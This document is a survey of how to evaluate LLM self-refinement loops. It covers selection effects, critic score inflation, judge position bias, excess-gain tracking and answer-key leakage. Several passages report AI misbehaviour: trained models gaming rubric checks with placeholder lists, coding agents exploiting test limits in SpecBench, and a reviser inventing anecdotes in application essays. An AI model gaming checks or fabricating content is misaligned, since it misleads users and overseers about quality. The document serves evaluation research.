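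*PACE* (2026) proposes a test that goes through questions one at a time and accepts a candidate once the evidence for it is strong enough. The test limits the chance of a false acceptance in each decision, not over a whole run. At a 5% limit, 100 worthless candidates could still produce five false acceptances on average. Hu and Tang add that the limit holds only for a single candidate chosen in advance and tested on fresh questions. It no longer holds if the candidate is first picked as the best of four, or if the questions are reused.

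### Rescoring the kept draft

Acceptance rules change which draft the loop keeps. To correct the reported gain without changing the loop, one can score the kept draft again after selection ends. The noise in the new scores had no influence on the choice, so on average selection does not inflate them. The round 0 draft needs fresh scores too, because an unluckily low first score makes every later draft look like an improvement. The reported gain should be the difference between the two drafts' average fresh scores, excluding the old scores.

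In the example with eight drafts, the noise in one score has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. Scoring each of the two drafts with ten fresh calls would give a difference with a standard error of about 1.6 points, enough to detect a real gain of 3.6 points but not to measure it precisely. The fresh scores also should not be used to choose between drafts. Someone who dislikes the result, runs the loop again and reports the better of the two rescored drafts reintroduces the selection effect.

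Hu and Tang tested the equivalent for their loops by scoring the first and current instructions on 64 unused questions, which took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the loop's budget. In loops that selected on 16 questions, this audit removed the average overstatement of 10.8 points and cut the typical error of a reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. But the average real gain was only 6.2 points, so a single audit of this size often can't show whether a particular loop helped.

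The correction also matters outside these loops. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) ranked models on half the tasks of a benchmark and rescored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the top model's first score was off by 2.38 points on average. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, they estimate that selection inflates the leading score by 0.9 points, slightly more than the median gain of 0.8 points when a new entry took the lead in 2025.

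Rescoring a draft with fresh critic calls removes only noise. A bias, such as a tendency to score cheerful notices higher, recurs at every call. Some critics run at settings that make them return nearly the same score every time, so rescoring changes almost nothing. The score may still be wrong, and the loop may still have picked the draft whose score the error raised most.

### A verdict that repeated and was still wrong

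*Reels-RSI* (Lin, 2026) gives an example of such a bias. It describes a system in which a language model follows a written playbook to write the script and animation code for short explainer videos. In one experiment, a model revised the playbook, and the system made videos on eight topics with the old and new versions. A judge model saw still images and a summary of each pair, without knowing which playbook had produced which video, and voted three times per topic. The new playbook won 11 of 12 votes on the four topics whose results had informed the revision, and 8 of 12 on the other four.

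Lin later made about 170 more judge calls on the same videos. In each of three repeats, the original judge preferred the new playbook on all eight topics, so the result held up under fresh calls.

Sorting the votes by presentation order showed that the judge favored the video it saw second. It chose the new playbook's video all 48 times that video came second, but only 14 of the 24 times that video came first. Overall, the judge picked the second video 81% of the time, and two other judge models did so 67% and 62% of the time.

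The voting scheme had alternated the order of the videos, but each topic got three votes, so the new video was shown second in two of them. A judge that always picked the second video would have given the new playbook a 2–1 win on every topic, or 8 votes to 4 over four topics, which is exactly the result on the second group.

Showing the videos in each order equally often would have removed the extra votes, but half of all votes would still have depended on position alone. Lin instead counted each side's wins only when its video came first. By that rule, the new playbook won five topics and tied three. It won 8 of 12 such votes on the first group of topics and 6 of 12 on the second, which is not statistical evidence of improvement. The same judge's rubric scores for the two versions also differed by less than a point on average, on a scale from 20 to 100.

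Correcting for order dealt with only one recurring error. Lin read all 16 scripts and found that the new versions had dropped 13 facts and added six. The new video about the Battle of Red Cliffs, for example, never named the alliance that won it. The judge saw only stills and a summary, so calling it more times was unlikely to reveal the missing facts. Lin didn't ask viewers which videos they preferred, so the study doesn't show whether the livelier pictures were worth the lost facts.

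### Who counted the wins in Refine-n-Judge

When a paper reports that a loop's final drafts usually win, it matters whether the same judge chose those drafts and decided the wins. In Refine-n-Judge, Cayir and colleagues had a single model, such as Llama 3.3-70B, revise each answer and judge the revisions until it judged the previous version better or reached ten revisions.

GPT-4 judged most of the comparisons. It preferred the loop's answers to the best of ten unrevised answers from the same model 98.4% of the time. Since GPT-4 hadn't chosen the drafts, luck in the loop's own verdicts can't have produced that figure. A preference shared by GPT-4 and the loop's judge could have contributed to it.

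The team then fine-tuned two Llama models on the loop's final answers and two more on the original data. Four judges compared the results. The percentages show how often each judge preferred the model trained on the loop's answers.

| Judge | Smaller model (8B) | Larger model (70B) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 61.6% | 68.5% |
| Gemini | 64.2% | 69.2% |
| Claude | 62.1% | 70.9% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 69.3% | 72.1% |

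Llama 3.3-70B gave the highest figure in both columns, as one would expect if the training data reflected its own preferences. But the other judges also preferred the loop's version, so Llama's preferences alone don't explain the result. The exact size of the gain is less certain, because the paper's introduction gives GPT-4's figures as 70% and 75%.

Cayir and colleagues also had the loop's judge repeat each decision ten times, with the answers in random order. It agreed with its first verdict 100% of the time on the first revision, but only 80% by the fourth. Agreement was close to 50% when it compared the last accepted answer with the one it had rejected. The judge may have been guessing or choosing by position, which would also give 50% when the order is random. Either way, the verdict that ended the loop carried almost no information about quality. If the judge chooses at random once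 the drafts are equally good, the loop will accept an average of one more revision, with no gain in quality, before it stops.

The acronym task gives the firmest evidence of a real gain, because the researchers could check whether each acronym was correct without a judge. The loop's answers were right 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for answers written in one go.

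## The gap between critic score and quality over successive rounds

Fresh scores remove the luck from a reported gain but not the critic's bias. To find out whether that bias grows as a loop runs, evaluators have to score the drafts from every round with both the critic and an independent measure, and compare how the two scores change across rounds.

The measure to track is excess gain, the critic's gain since round 0 minus the independent measure's gain over the same rounds. It equals the growth of the gap, so any constant leniency cancels out. Hu and Tang do the same subtraction for their loops, taking the amount by which the final score is too high and subtracting the amount by which the starting score was too high.

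Suppose a critic and a panel of readers score 40 library notices out of ten after each round, with these averages:

| | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic score | 5.0 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| Readers' score | 4.0 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Gap | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Critic's gain since round 0 | – | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Readers' gain since round 0 | – | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
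| Excess gain | – | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

Before any revision, the critic already scored the notices a point higher than the readers did, so the loop didn't cause that part of the gap. After round 1, the critic's score had risen by 1.5 points, 0.3 more than the readers' score. After round 3, it had risen by 3.3 points, 2.2 more than the readers'. The third round made the notices worse by the readers' standard, lowering their score by 0.4, but someone who saw only the critic's scores would have kept revising because those rose by 0.8.

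Excess gain is only an estimate of inflation, because the readers' scores also have errors. If the readers overrated the notices by half a point more at round 3 than at round 0, perhaps because they also liked the cheerful wording, inflation would be 2.7 points instead of 2.2. Excess gain doesn't include any growing bias that the critic and the independent measure share.

### Why direction matters more than size

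A judge with a fixed bias adds the same amount to its score in every round, which moves its curve up or down without changing the shape. Two judges with fixed biases would therefore produce parallel curves, however far apart. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) base a test for reward hacking on this argument in *Rubric Dropout*. They look for one judge's score falling while the other's rises, which a fixed bias in either judge cannot cause, and never interpret the size of the gap.

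Their experiment used reinforcement learning instead of a revision loop, but the same protocol works for both. They trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, to answer medical and science questions. GPT-4o mini checked each answer against a rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it accepted. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from a different developer, also graded the model's answers to separate benchmark questions. Claude's grades never affected training. Claude cost 20 times as much, so the researchers could afford it for these periodic checks but not for grading every training answer.

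On the medical questions, both scores rose until about step 240, when Claude's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 points to 44. On the science questions, Claude's score fell by 21.5 points between its peak and step 600. Yang and colleagues compare this with a 2022 study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of reward models, which learn to score text. As training against such a model continued, the score from a separate "gold" measure rose and then fell.

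A widening gap between critic score and quality is weaker evidence of inflation than the two moving in opposite directions. The gap can grow as the text gets better if each point of real improvement adds two points to the critic's score. With pass/fail verdicts, which Yang and colleagues used for each criterion, the gap can also widen because quality falls. If a critic accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a drop in accuracy from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the pass rate from 0.60 to 0.54 and widens the gap from 0.10 to 0.14, with no change in the critic's error rates. In both cases, the critic score still moves in the same direction as quality.

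The argument doesn't cover an outside judge whose errors change as the text changes. Claude might have judged later answers more harshly because of a style that the trained model adopted. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also examined the answers. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria about structure but add little content. On the science questions, every late answer ran to the length limit. The judges' disagreements were also one-sided, as GPT-4o mini rejected something that Claude accepted in no more than 3.1% of cases. These checks make it less likely that Claude's errors changed in this way, although no human readers confirmed the decline.

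As a remedy, the researchers left out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no single criterion earned a reward every time. With about half the criteria removed, Claude's average score late in training was 30.1% instead of 28.2% on the medical questions and 57.4% instead of 50.4% on the science questions. Most of the benefit came from a smaller decline after the peak, so comparing only the best checkpoints would have missed it. The best scores were much closer, at 31.5% and 31.2% on the medical questions.

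### Essays edited by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Pan and colleagues tracked critic score and quality in a loop that edited text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each revised 23 human-written personal essays for college applications over five rounds. The critic and the reviser could each see either one or three earlier rounds, which made four settings. Each model therefore produced 92 series of six versions, counting the originals.

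For the independent measure, the researchers hired 23 raters who were native English speakers with a humanities degree or a job teaching humanities. The raters first had to pass a trial on essays of known quality. Three raters scored each essay with the critic's rubric. The researchers shuffled the essays, and no rater saw two from the same series, so nobody could credit an essay for looking better than an earlier version.

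GPT-3.5 as critic gave the original essays about the same scores as the raters did, but it scored the revised essays much higher than they did. Its scores levelled off towards the end, while the raters' scores fell in the last round. The critic and the raters agreed well only on conventions (grammar and punctuation), where both sets of scores kept rising. On the other criteria, the raters saw no improvement after the first round or saw the essays get worse in the last few rounds.

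A second copy of GPT-3.5 scored the same essays with the same rubric, but without seeing the conversation that had produced them. Its scores stayed close to the raters' and showed little of the inflation, so the model's general tendencies in scoring essays don't explain it.

When the critic and reviser saw the same number of earlier rounds, the critic's scores moved away from the raters', and more so with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant, though with 23 essays per setting, a moderate gap could have gone undetected. Pan and colleagues suggest that a critic and a reviser with the same history come to misread the rubric in the same ways. This would explain the pattern, but they didn't test it directly.

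GPT-4 showed a weaker effect. Its scores were higher than the raters' in the middle rounds, but the raters' scores rose again in the later ones, which narrowed the gap. The researchers took this as a sign that stronger models may be less prone to inflation, but left the question open.

Two series in the paper's appendix show individual cases behind the averages. In one, a student describes leading a school choral speaking team. GPT-3.5 returned the essay apparently unchanged in the third round, yet its score for detail dropped from 9 to 7 and its score for depth from 9 to 8. A two-point change on one criterion of one essay can therefore be pure noise. By the fifth round, the essay had lost the student's joke about finishing in the top three and gained two sentences and a new closing paragraph about leadership.

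In the other series, GPT-4's critique of an essay about happiness called for personal anecdotes. The reviser made one up about a hard semester at college, and the critic's depth score rose from 7 to 9. In the next round the reviser added a best friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer. In a college application, these inventions are false statements about the applicant's life. The raters could hardly have penalised them, because each rater saw only one essay and could not tell which stories were true. Such additions could even explain some of the late rise in the raters' scores for GPT-4, in which case the excess gain would understate the inflation.

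### Ten rounds of translation

Xu and colleagues studied a wider range of models and tasks. They had six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, translate 100 sentences from each of four languages into English. They also had models solve maths problems and write texts that included about 30 given words. The models critiqued and revised their own work for up to ten rounds.

The study uses two statistics. The first is the average bias over all items. The second, distance skewness, measures how unevenly the biases for single items fall on either side of zero. If x₁, x₂ and so on are those biases, then:

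distance skewness = 1 − (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ|) ÷ (sum of |xᵢ + xⱼ|)

Both sums run over all ordered pairs of items, including each item paired with itself. The result is 0 when overestimates and underestimates mirror each other and 1 when the critic overrates every item by the same amount. If a critic underrates two translations by 1 point each and overrates a third by 2, its average bias is zero, but the sums are 12 and 16, so the distance skewness is 1 − 12/16 = 0.25. Distance skewness can therefore reveal a few large overestimates that many small underestimates cancel out in the average.

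Having people score every translation would have cost too much, so the researchers used BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a reference translation. By that measure, quality stayed about level over the rounds while GPT-4 and Gemini gave their own translations higher and higher scores. This bias grew for all the models on average, and it was larger for GPT-3.5 and the open models than for GPT-4 and Gemini.

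The graduate student's scores for 50 Yoruba translations at both the start and end of the loop support this. GPT-4's distance skewness rose from 0.452 to 0.692 as its bias grew. The table gives the average scores, on the scale from −25 to 0, and the resulting excess gain.

| Model | Own score, round 0 | Own score, round 10 | Human score, round 0 | Human score, round 10 | Excess gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
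| GPT-4 | −6.92 | −0.52 | −15.0 | −15.1 | 6.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | −2.61 | −0.03 | −22.2 | −21.9 | 2.3 |
| Gemini | −8.92 | −0.72 | −17.3 | −18.3 | 9.2 |

After ten rounds, all three models rated their translations as nearly perfect, but the student's scores had hardly changed. For example, GPT-4 gave a perfect score to the mistranslated sentence about diabetic mice, even though the central error was still there. Gemini's excess gain is less certain than the others because the paper lists its bias at round 0 as 9.62, while the average scores imply 8.38. The listed bias would give an excess gain of 8.0. With only one human rater, the results can't show how much another person's scores would have differed.

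The loop sometimes improved the text even when the critic's scores were inflated. In the task with 30 given words, GPT-3.5 included all of them in only about 2% of its first texts, but in about 20% by the fifth round. Real progress stopped around then, and the model's own estimate of its progress rose much faster than the real gain. The translations also became more fluent and easier to understand, according to another automatic measure, though their accuracy did not improve.

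### How much of the growth came from selection

Xu and colleagues studied a loop that kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the current version. Under this rule, the kept version's score can never fall, even if no revision improves quality.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. If ten revisions are exactly as good as the first translation, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, the final score is the highest of 11 draws, which averages about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. GPT-4's score for its own translations rose by 6.4 points, so errors with a standard deviation of 4 points could produce the whole rise. Each major error lowers the score by 5 points, so a critic that flagged each of two or three doubtful phrases about half the time would have a standard deviation of roughly that size. The true effect was probably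 smaller, because the scale stops at 0 and a revision often repeats most of the text before it.

Another test in the same paper shows that choosing among drafts can raise bias without any revision. Each of three open models wrote several translations of each sentence and picked the one it scored highest. Increasing the number of candidates from one to 32 raised the bias from 14.8 to 18.5 points for DeepSeek-MoE, from 12.4 to 18.5 for Mixtral and from 8.75 to 20.9 for LLaMA2-7B.

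Other evidence suggests that selection isn't the whole explanation. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to paraphrase 100 translations by a different system, without trying to improve them. They didn't select among the results. Quality fell according to BLEURT, but each model's bias increased, which suggests that the models overrate text in their own style. Pan and colleagues' loop also kept every revision, and GPT-3.5's scores still moved away from the raters'.

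Selection may well account for a large part of the growth in the translation loop, but the published figures don't show how large. Rescoring the first and last translations would have removed the random part. Scores for the rejected revisions would have helped with the rest by showing whether the critic's bias also grew in those drafts.

### What newer models show

GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4 are several generations old, so the size of their score inflation is weak evidence about current models. More recent evidence is mixed, and most of it covers only part of the comparison.

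In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chart of the factors that predicted rice yields on a Japanese farm and asked it to write advice for farmers. In each of ten further rounds, the model looked for gaps in its analysis, wrote code to fill them and revised the advice. Twelve crop scientists and 14 language-model judges then scored all 11 versions in random order on seven criteria.

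Both panels' average scores rose by about a third, peaked at round 3 or 4, and then declined. The crop scientists rated the last versions below the first. Their scores for conciseness fell from the start. Scores for attention to cost rose, although the model had no data to support its economic reasoning.

The language-model judges scored every criterion 1.4 to 2.3 points higher than the scientists did, but ranked the versions similarly, with rank correlations between 0.58 and 0.90. These judges took no part in the loop, so the result doesn't show how Claude Sonnet 4 would have scored its own revisions. The study also follows a single series of 11 texts, and finding out whether the peak usually comes at round 3 would require more series, not just more raters.

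*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) tested seven newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. In each run, one model found and analysed a dataset and wrote a short paper about it. The same model or another one graded the project against a 26-item rubric, and the first model revised it twice. Over 147 runs, the average grade rose from 59% to 76%, with the first revision adding 13 points and the second adding 5. About a third of the total rise came from fewer projects getting a zero.

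Models gave their own final projects about 9 points more than the other graders did. This gap is from one round, so it could be constant leniency or inflation that grew over the rounds. Subtracting the same gap for the first submissions would show which, and this is possible because all seven models graded those too. The scores are also noisy. When a grader scored the same project three times, its scores differed by almost 4 points on average, and about half of the changes between rounds were within that noise. A 5-point gain on one project may therefore be noise, although an average over 147 runs can still show a gain of that size reliably.

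The experiment also recorded whether each project's code ran and its paper compiled. The average grade rose by at least 3 points for every writing model, but the number of projects that ran fell from 17 of 21 to 12 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and rose from 11 to 20 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These results are not an independent measure, because the writers and graders saw them during the loop, and a project can improve in other respects while its code breaks. But they show that grades can rise whether something users care about gets better or worse.

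Program-based tests give clearer evidence that gaps still widen. In *SpecBench* (2026), agents built on three frontier models repeatedly optimised code against public tests, and researchers checked the results on hidden tasks. The rate of reward hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8% after 100. The agents were exploiting the limits of the tests rather than a judge's preferences, because no language-model critic was involved.

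*RefineBench* (2025) scored models' answers against fixed checklists over several turns of refinement, which gives an independent measure of quality but no critic's score to compare it with. Without feedback, most changes were small. One version of Qwen3-30B lost 1.6 points and its reasoning version gained 1.4, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached only 31.3%. If a critic's score had risen steadily in a loop like this, nearly all of the rise would have been inflation. With explicit feedback on what to fix, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 94.3% by the third turn, so the models could revise well when told what was wrong.

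Other recent papers report only scores from inside the loop. *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026) reports that story scores rose with all five editor models, which were also the critics in the loop. The paper considers whether the models favoured their own work and concludes, from a reading of some examples, that the rubric reduced the problem. Reading examples might catch obvious failures, but it can't show how much of the rise in scores exceeds the real improvement. *Vibe Patenting* (2026) reports that a judge's average score for quickly written patent drafts rose from 5.43 to 6.71 over four rounds, and warns against assuming that professionals would see an equal improvement.

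### How to track the gap

Tracking the gap requires a fixed set of items, such as 40 requests for notices, and every item has to count in every round, even if it leaves the loop early. *CoBG* (2026) describes a loop that repaired board-game rulebooks and stopped work on a game when the critic found no flaw or rejected the latest revision. The third round revised only 91 of the 207 games. An average over those 91 would have described a different and probably harder group than the average at round 0. The researchers instead scored all 207 games after every round, using the last accepted version of any game that had stopped. The scores came from the loop's own critic, so they provide the critic-score curve but not the quality curve.

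The evaluators should save every draft and score them after the loop has ended, so that nothing they learn can influence the revisions. They should shuffle the drafts and remove any sign of the round, because raters who know they are reading a fifth revision may expect it to be good. Shuffling also prevents a gradual change in the raters' strictness from looking like a change in the text.

Having the critic rescore the shuffled drafts, one at a time and without the conversation, gives three curves to compare: the scores the loop recorded, the critic's fresh scores and the independent measure. If the recorded gain is 3.3 points, the fresh gain 2.0 and the readers' gain 1.1, the recorded gain is 2.2 points too high. Of that excess, 1.3 points come from selection or from the critic seeing the conversation. The other 0.9 come from a bias that remains when the critic reads each draft alone, as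 far as the readers' scores can be trusted.

Subtracting one gain from the other only makes sense if both measures use the same scale. The simplest way to ensure this is to give the critic and the raters the same rubric and range, as Pan and colleagues did. Xu and colleagues had to convert BLEURT scores, which run from about 0 to 1, to the human scale from −25 to 0. They matched percentiles using 28,125 translations that had both kinds of score, so a BLEURT score at the 70th percentile became the human score at the 70th percentile. The conversion has to come from separate data and stay the same for all rounds, because matching the two distributions again in each round would make their averages equal and hide any excess gain. Without a common scale, evaluators can still report whether the two curves moved in the same direction.

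The uncertainty of the result depends mainly on the number of items, and one way to estimate it is to resample them. The evaluators calculate the excess gain for each of the 40 notices, then draw 40 notices at random with replacement and average their excess gains. They repeat the draw a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the averages gives an interval for the excess gain.

When an item is drawn, all its drafts must stay together, because they share a topic and much of their text. Pan and colleagues' 92 series per model came from 23 essays. If excess gains varied between essays with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the four series from each essay behaved alike, the 95% interval would extend about 0.8 points on either side of the average. Treating the 92 series as independent would make the interval half as wide as it should be.

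Resampling items misses differences between runs of the whole loop when chance affects all items together. This is most likely when the loop trains a model or rewrites shared instructions. In a replication by Zhou, five training runs with different random seeds had excess gains between −0.04 and 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only three were clearly positive. Someone who had run only one of the other two seeds would have concluded that the judge was reliable.

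### When to stop

The gains in these experiments often came early. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) found diminishing gains for all three models it tested, while costs grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. It proves that, under conditions matching these findings, the best stopping policy uses the same threshold in every round. In its experiments, this policy did better than stopping after a fixed number of rounds.

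If a critic increasingly overrates the drafts, a loop that stops at a score of 8 will stop too soon, because the drafts reach that score before they are good enough to merit it. A loop that continues for as long as the critic score rises will tend to run too long. In the table of library notices, such a loop would have continued to round 3 and returned worse notices than it had at round 2.

Evaluators can avoid both errors by choosing the number of rounds on a pilot set. For example, they could decide in advance to stop before the first round that adds less than 0.2 points to the readers' score. For the library notices, the gains per round were 1.2, 0.3 and −0.4, so they would choose two rounds. They would then keep that number for new notices, regardless of how readers score them.

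The reported gain should also come from the new notices. Picking the best of several rounds from noisy averages creates a selection effect, just as picking the best of several drafts does, so the pilot gain at the chosen round will tend to be too high. The same applies to the peak in Yamaguchi and colleagues' study, since they used the same ratings to locate it and measure its height. They suggest that language-model judges could find the peak in future, once researchers have checked those judges against experts. This would cost much less than having 12 crop scientists read every version, and the judges would only need to rank the versions correctly.

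## Checking revisions on tasks with known answers

Having human readers track quality from round to round is expensive. For some tasks, a program can check whether the result is right, which provides a cheaper independent measure.

An answer key lists the right answer to each question. A hidden test suite is a set of inputs with known outputs, and evaluators use it to test the code that the loop produced. A constraint check tests whether a text meets a stated condition, such as giving the dates 3 to 14 March. Cheerful wording can't change the result of any of these checks. Evaluators can also use the results to measure the critic's true- and false-positive rates in each round.

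These measures detect only the errors they test for. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the task is to find every root of an equation, and a solution lists 2 and −1 but omits −2. A program that only substitutes the listed roots into the equation will confirm both and accept the incomplete answer. Checking against a full answer key would catch the omission.

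The answer key and any verdicts based on it must stay outside the loop. A reviser with access to the key can copy answers from it, and one given the list of failed tests can write code that handles only those inputs. Using verdicts only to choose which draft to keep or when to stop will still raise accuracy, even if the critique is worthless.

### Answers fixed and answers broken

A revision can correct a wrong answer or make a right one wrong. The change in accuracy is the number of answers corrected minus the number made wrong, divided by the number of questions, so accuracy can change little even when revisions do a lot of both.

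In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions, then review and revise their answers without outside help. One test used 400 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy went from 35.0% to 34.5%, but the underlying counts show that revision had a much larger effect than this small change suggests.

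| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 87 | 53 | 140 |
| Wrong at first | 51 | 209 | 260 |
| Total | 138 | 262 | 400 |

More than a quarter of the answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The revisions fixed 20% of the wrong answers and broke 38% of the right ones. These rates are more informative than the net change, because one can use them to estimate what the loop would do with better or worse first answers:

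change in accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × fix rate − accuracy × break rate

A loop that fixes 30% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones raises accuracy by 12.5 points for a model that starts at 50%, but lowers it by 1.5 points for a model that starts at 90%. The better model has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to break. The rates also differ between models, so evaluators have to measure them for each one.

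The counts also help estimate how much of the net change could be due to chance. If each of Haiku's 104 changes had been equally likely to fix or break an answer, the difference between fixed and broken answers would have a standard deviation of about 10 answers, or 2.5 points, so a drop of half a point is compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm. With only ten changed answers, the standard deviation would have been 0.8 points.

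### When the answer key decides when to stop

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on the 1,319 school maths problems in GSM8K. The model answered each problem, then twice reviewed its answer and answered again. Accuracy fell from 75.9% to 75.1% after the first review and to 74.7% after the second. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed its answer, it went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right.

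Earlier papers had reported large gains from similar loops. Huang and colleagues reproduced such gains by adding one rule that stopped the loop as soon as the answer matched the key. With this rule, GPT-3.5 reached 84.3%.

Under that rule, the loop revises only wrong answers, so it can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. The 84.3% is therefore the share of problems that GPT-3.5 got right in at least one of up to three attempts. It isn't evidence of self-correction, because the loop used the answer key to judge whether each answer was right, which was the part the model had trouble with.

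The table gives accuracy in per cent. The GPT-4 figures come from random samples of 200 questions per task.

| Model and task | First answer | Two rounds, no key | Up to two rounds, key stops the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Random guessing would also do well with the answer key. CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, has five options per question. If the key shows that the first answer is wrong, a random guess among the other four will be right a quarter of the time. If that guess is also wrong, a guess among the remaining three will be right a third of the time. Two rounds of guessing would therefore fix half of all the wrong answers. That would have raised GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, nearly as high as the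 loop did, and GPT-4 from 82.0% to 91.0%, well above the loop's 85.5%.

Later models show a similar difference. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*, a 2025 paper on training models to check themselves, reports that a Llama 3 model using Self-Refine scored 39.4% on one set of maths problems without the answer key and 57.0% with it.

Stopping the loop when an answer passes a check is legitimate if the same check will be available when people use the loop. For example, a programmer with a test suite can let a loop run until the code passes. The gain is then real, though much of it comes from the tests, and measuring it requires tests that the loop hasn't used.

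A model told that its answer is wrong may still be unable to fix it. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) told five models only whether their previous answers to 709 four-option maths questions were right. A model that drops its wrong answer and guesses among the other three options will be right a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3% of its wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%. GPT-4o did no better than guessing, and Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large fixed only about 17%, presumably because they often stuck with the wrong answer. All five models kept at least 97% of their right answers, which accounted for much of the benefit of being told whether they were right, especially for the weaker models.

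### What newer models gain without the key

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering and often check their own steps, which leaves less for a separate round of revision to fix. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that adding self-correction methods to such models brought only marginal gains.

The net change in accuracy again understates how many answers the revision changed. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reports that a second round of Self-Refine with OpenAI's o3-mini fixed two answers and broke two on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2025, leaving accuracy at 73.3%. On a word-sorting task, the second round fixed 8.75% of answers and broke 10%.

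Results depend heavily on the task. Besides the difficult reasoning questions, Stav and colleagues tested models on 234 logical formulas. For each one, a model had to find true-or-false values that satisfied every clause. The table gives the percentages of all answers that each model fixed and that it broke.

| Model | Formulas: fixed | Formulas: broken | Reasoning questions: fixed | Reasoning questions: broken |
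|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 | 2.1 | 8.5 | 9.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 0 | 12.75 | 13.25 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 3.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 | 0.4 | 15.5 | 9.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 2.93 |

Every model solved more formulas after revision and almost never made a correct answer wrong. Checking a proposed set of values is much easier than finding one that works, so a model can reliably tell when it has failed. However, only the revision instructions told the models to go through the clauses one by one, which may account for part of the gain.

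Current models can also gain from revision on hard maths. Zou and colleagues ran up to three turns of Self-Refine on 170 competition problems with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna. All four models improved, and average accuracy rose from 42.2% to 50.3%. Their own method splits a solution into claims, checks them in order, using mathematical software where needed, and restarts the solution from the first claim that fails. It raised average accuracy to 63.8%, fixing 152 of the 680 answers and breaking 5. In the runs with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it also produced and read about two and a half times as much text per problem as Self-Refine. The study counted empty or unreadable answers as wrong, so some of the fixes may be answers that were missing the first time.

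The title of Huang and colleagues' paper is therefore too strong for current models, some of which do improve their answers without being shown the correct ones. But none of these figures shows that the critique caused the improvement, since a second attempt without a critique might have improved the answers as much.

### Code that passed every visible test

When a loop uses some tests to improve code, a separate set of hidden tests can measure the result. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) mainly studies judges that must solve a task before seeing anyone else's solution, but it also reports runs with a standard judge.

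In those runs, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight solutions to a small Python task in each of 12 rounds, or 96 per run. Half of a solution's score was its pass rate on visible tests. The other half came from Claude Opus 4.8, acting as judge in a standard configuration of DeepEval, a widely used evaluation tool. The two highest-scoring solutions became the starting point for the next round, and the loop never used results from the hidden tests.

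One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 solutions scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden suite. The winning solution also merged intervals that don't touch, turning 1–2 and 3–4 into 1–4. None of the visible tests exposed this error. The judge described the faulty line accurately but cited it as a reason for a perfect score.

By the last round, the loop's average score was 0.97 in one run and 0.96 in the other, but the solutions passed only two-thirds of the hidden tests. The gap appeared in the first round, so much of it may be due to the judge's leniency rather than inflation. The loop did harm by selecting faulty solutions that the judge rated highly and building on them.

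On a task that involved reading durations, 37 solutions in one run and 41 in the other scored high but failed hidden tests, though both runs had recovered by the last round. The other two tasks produced no such cases because Sonnet 5 solved them from the start.

With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, only 4 of 96 interval solutions scored high but failed. Gozel then had both judges attempt the task three times each. Haiku solved it every time. Opus solved it once, and its two failed attempts had errors similar to the one it had praised. A judge's skill at the task may therefore matter more than its general ability, though three attempts per model is weak evidence.

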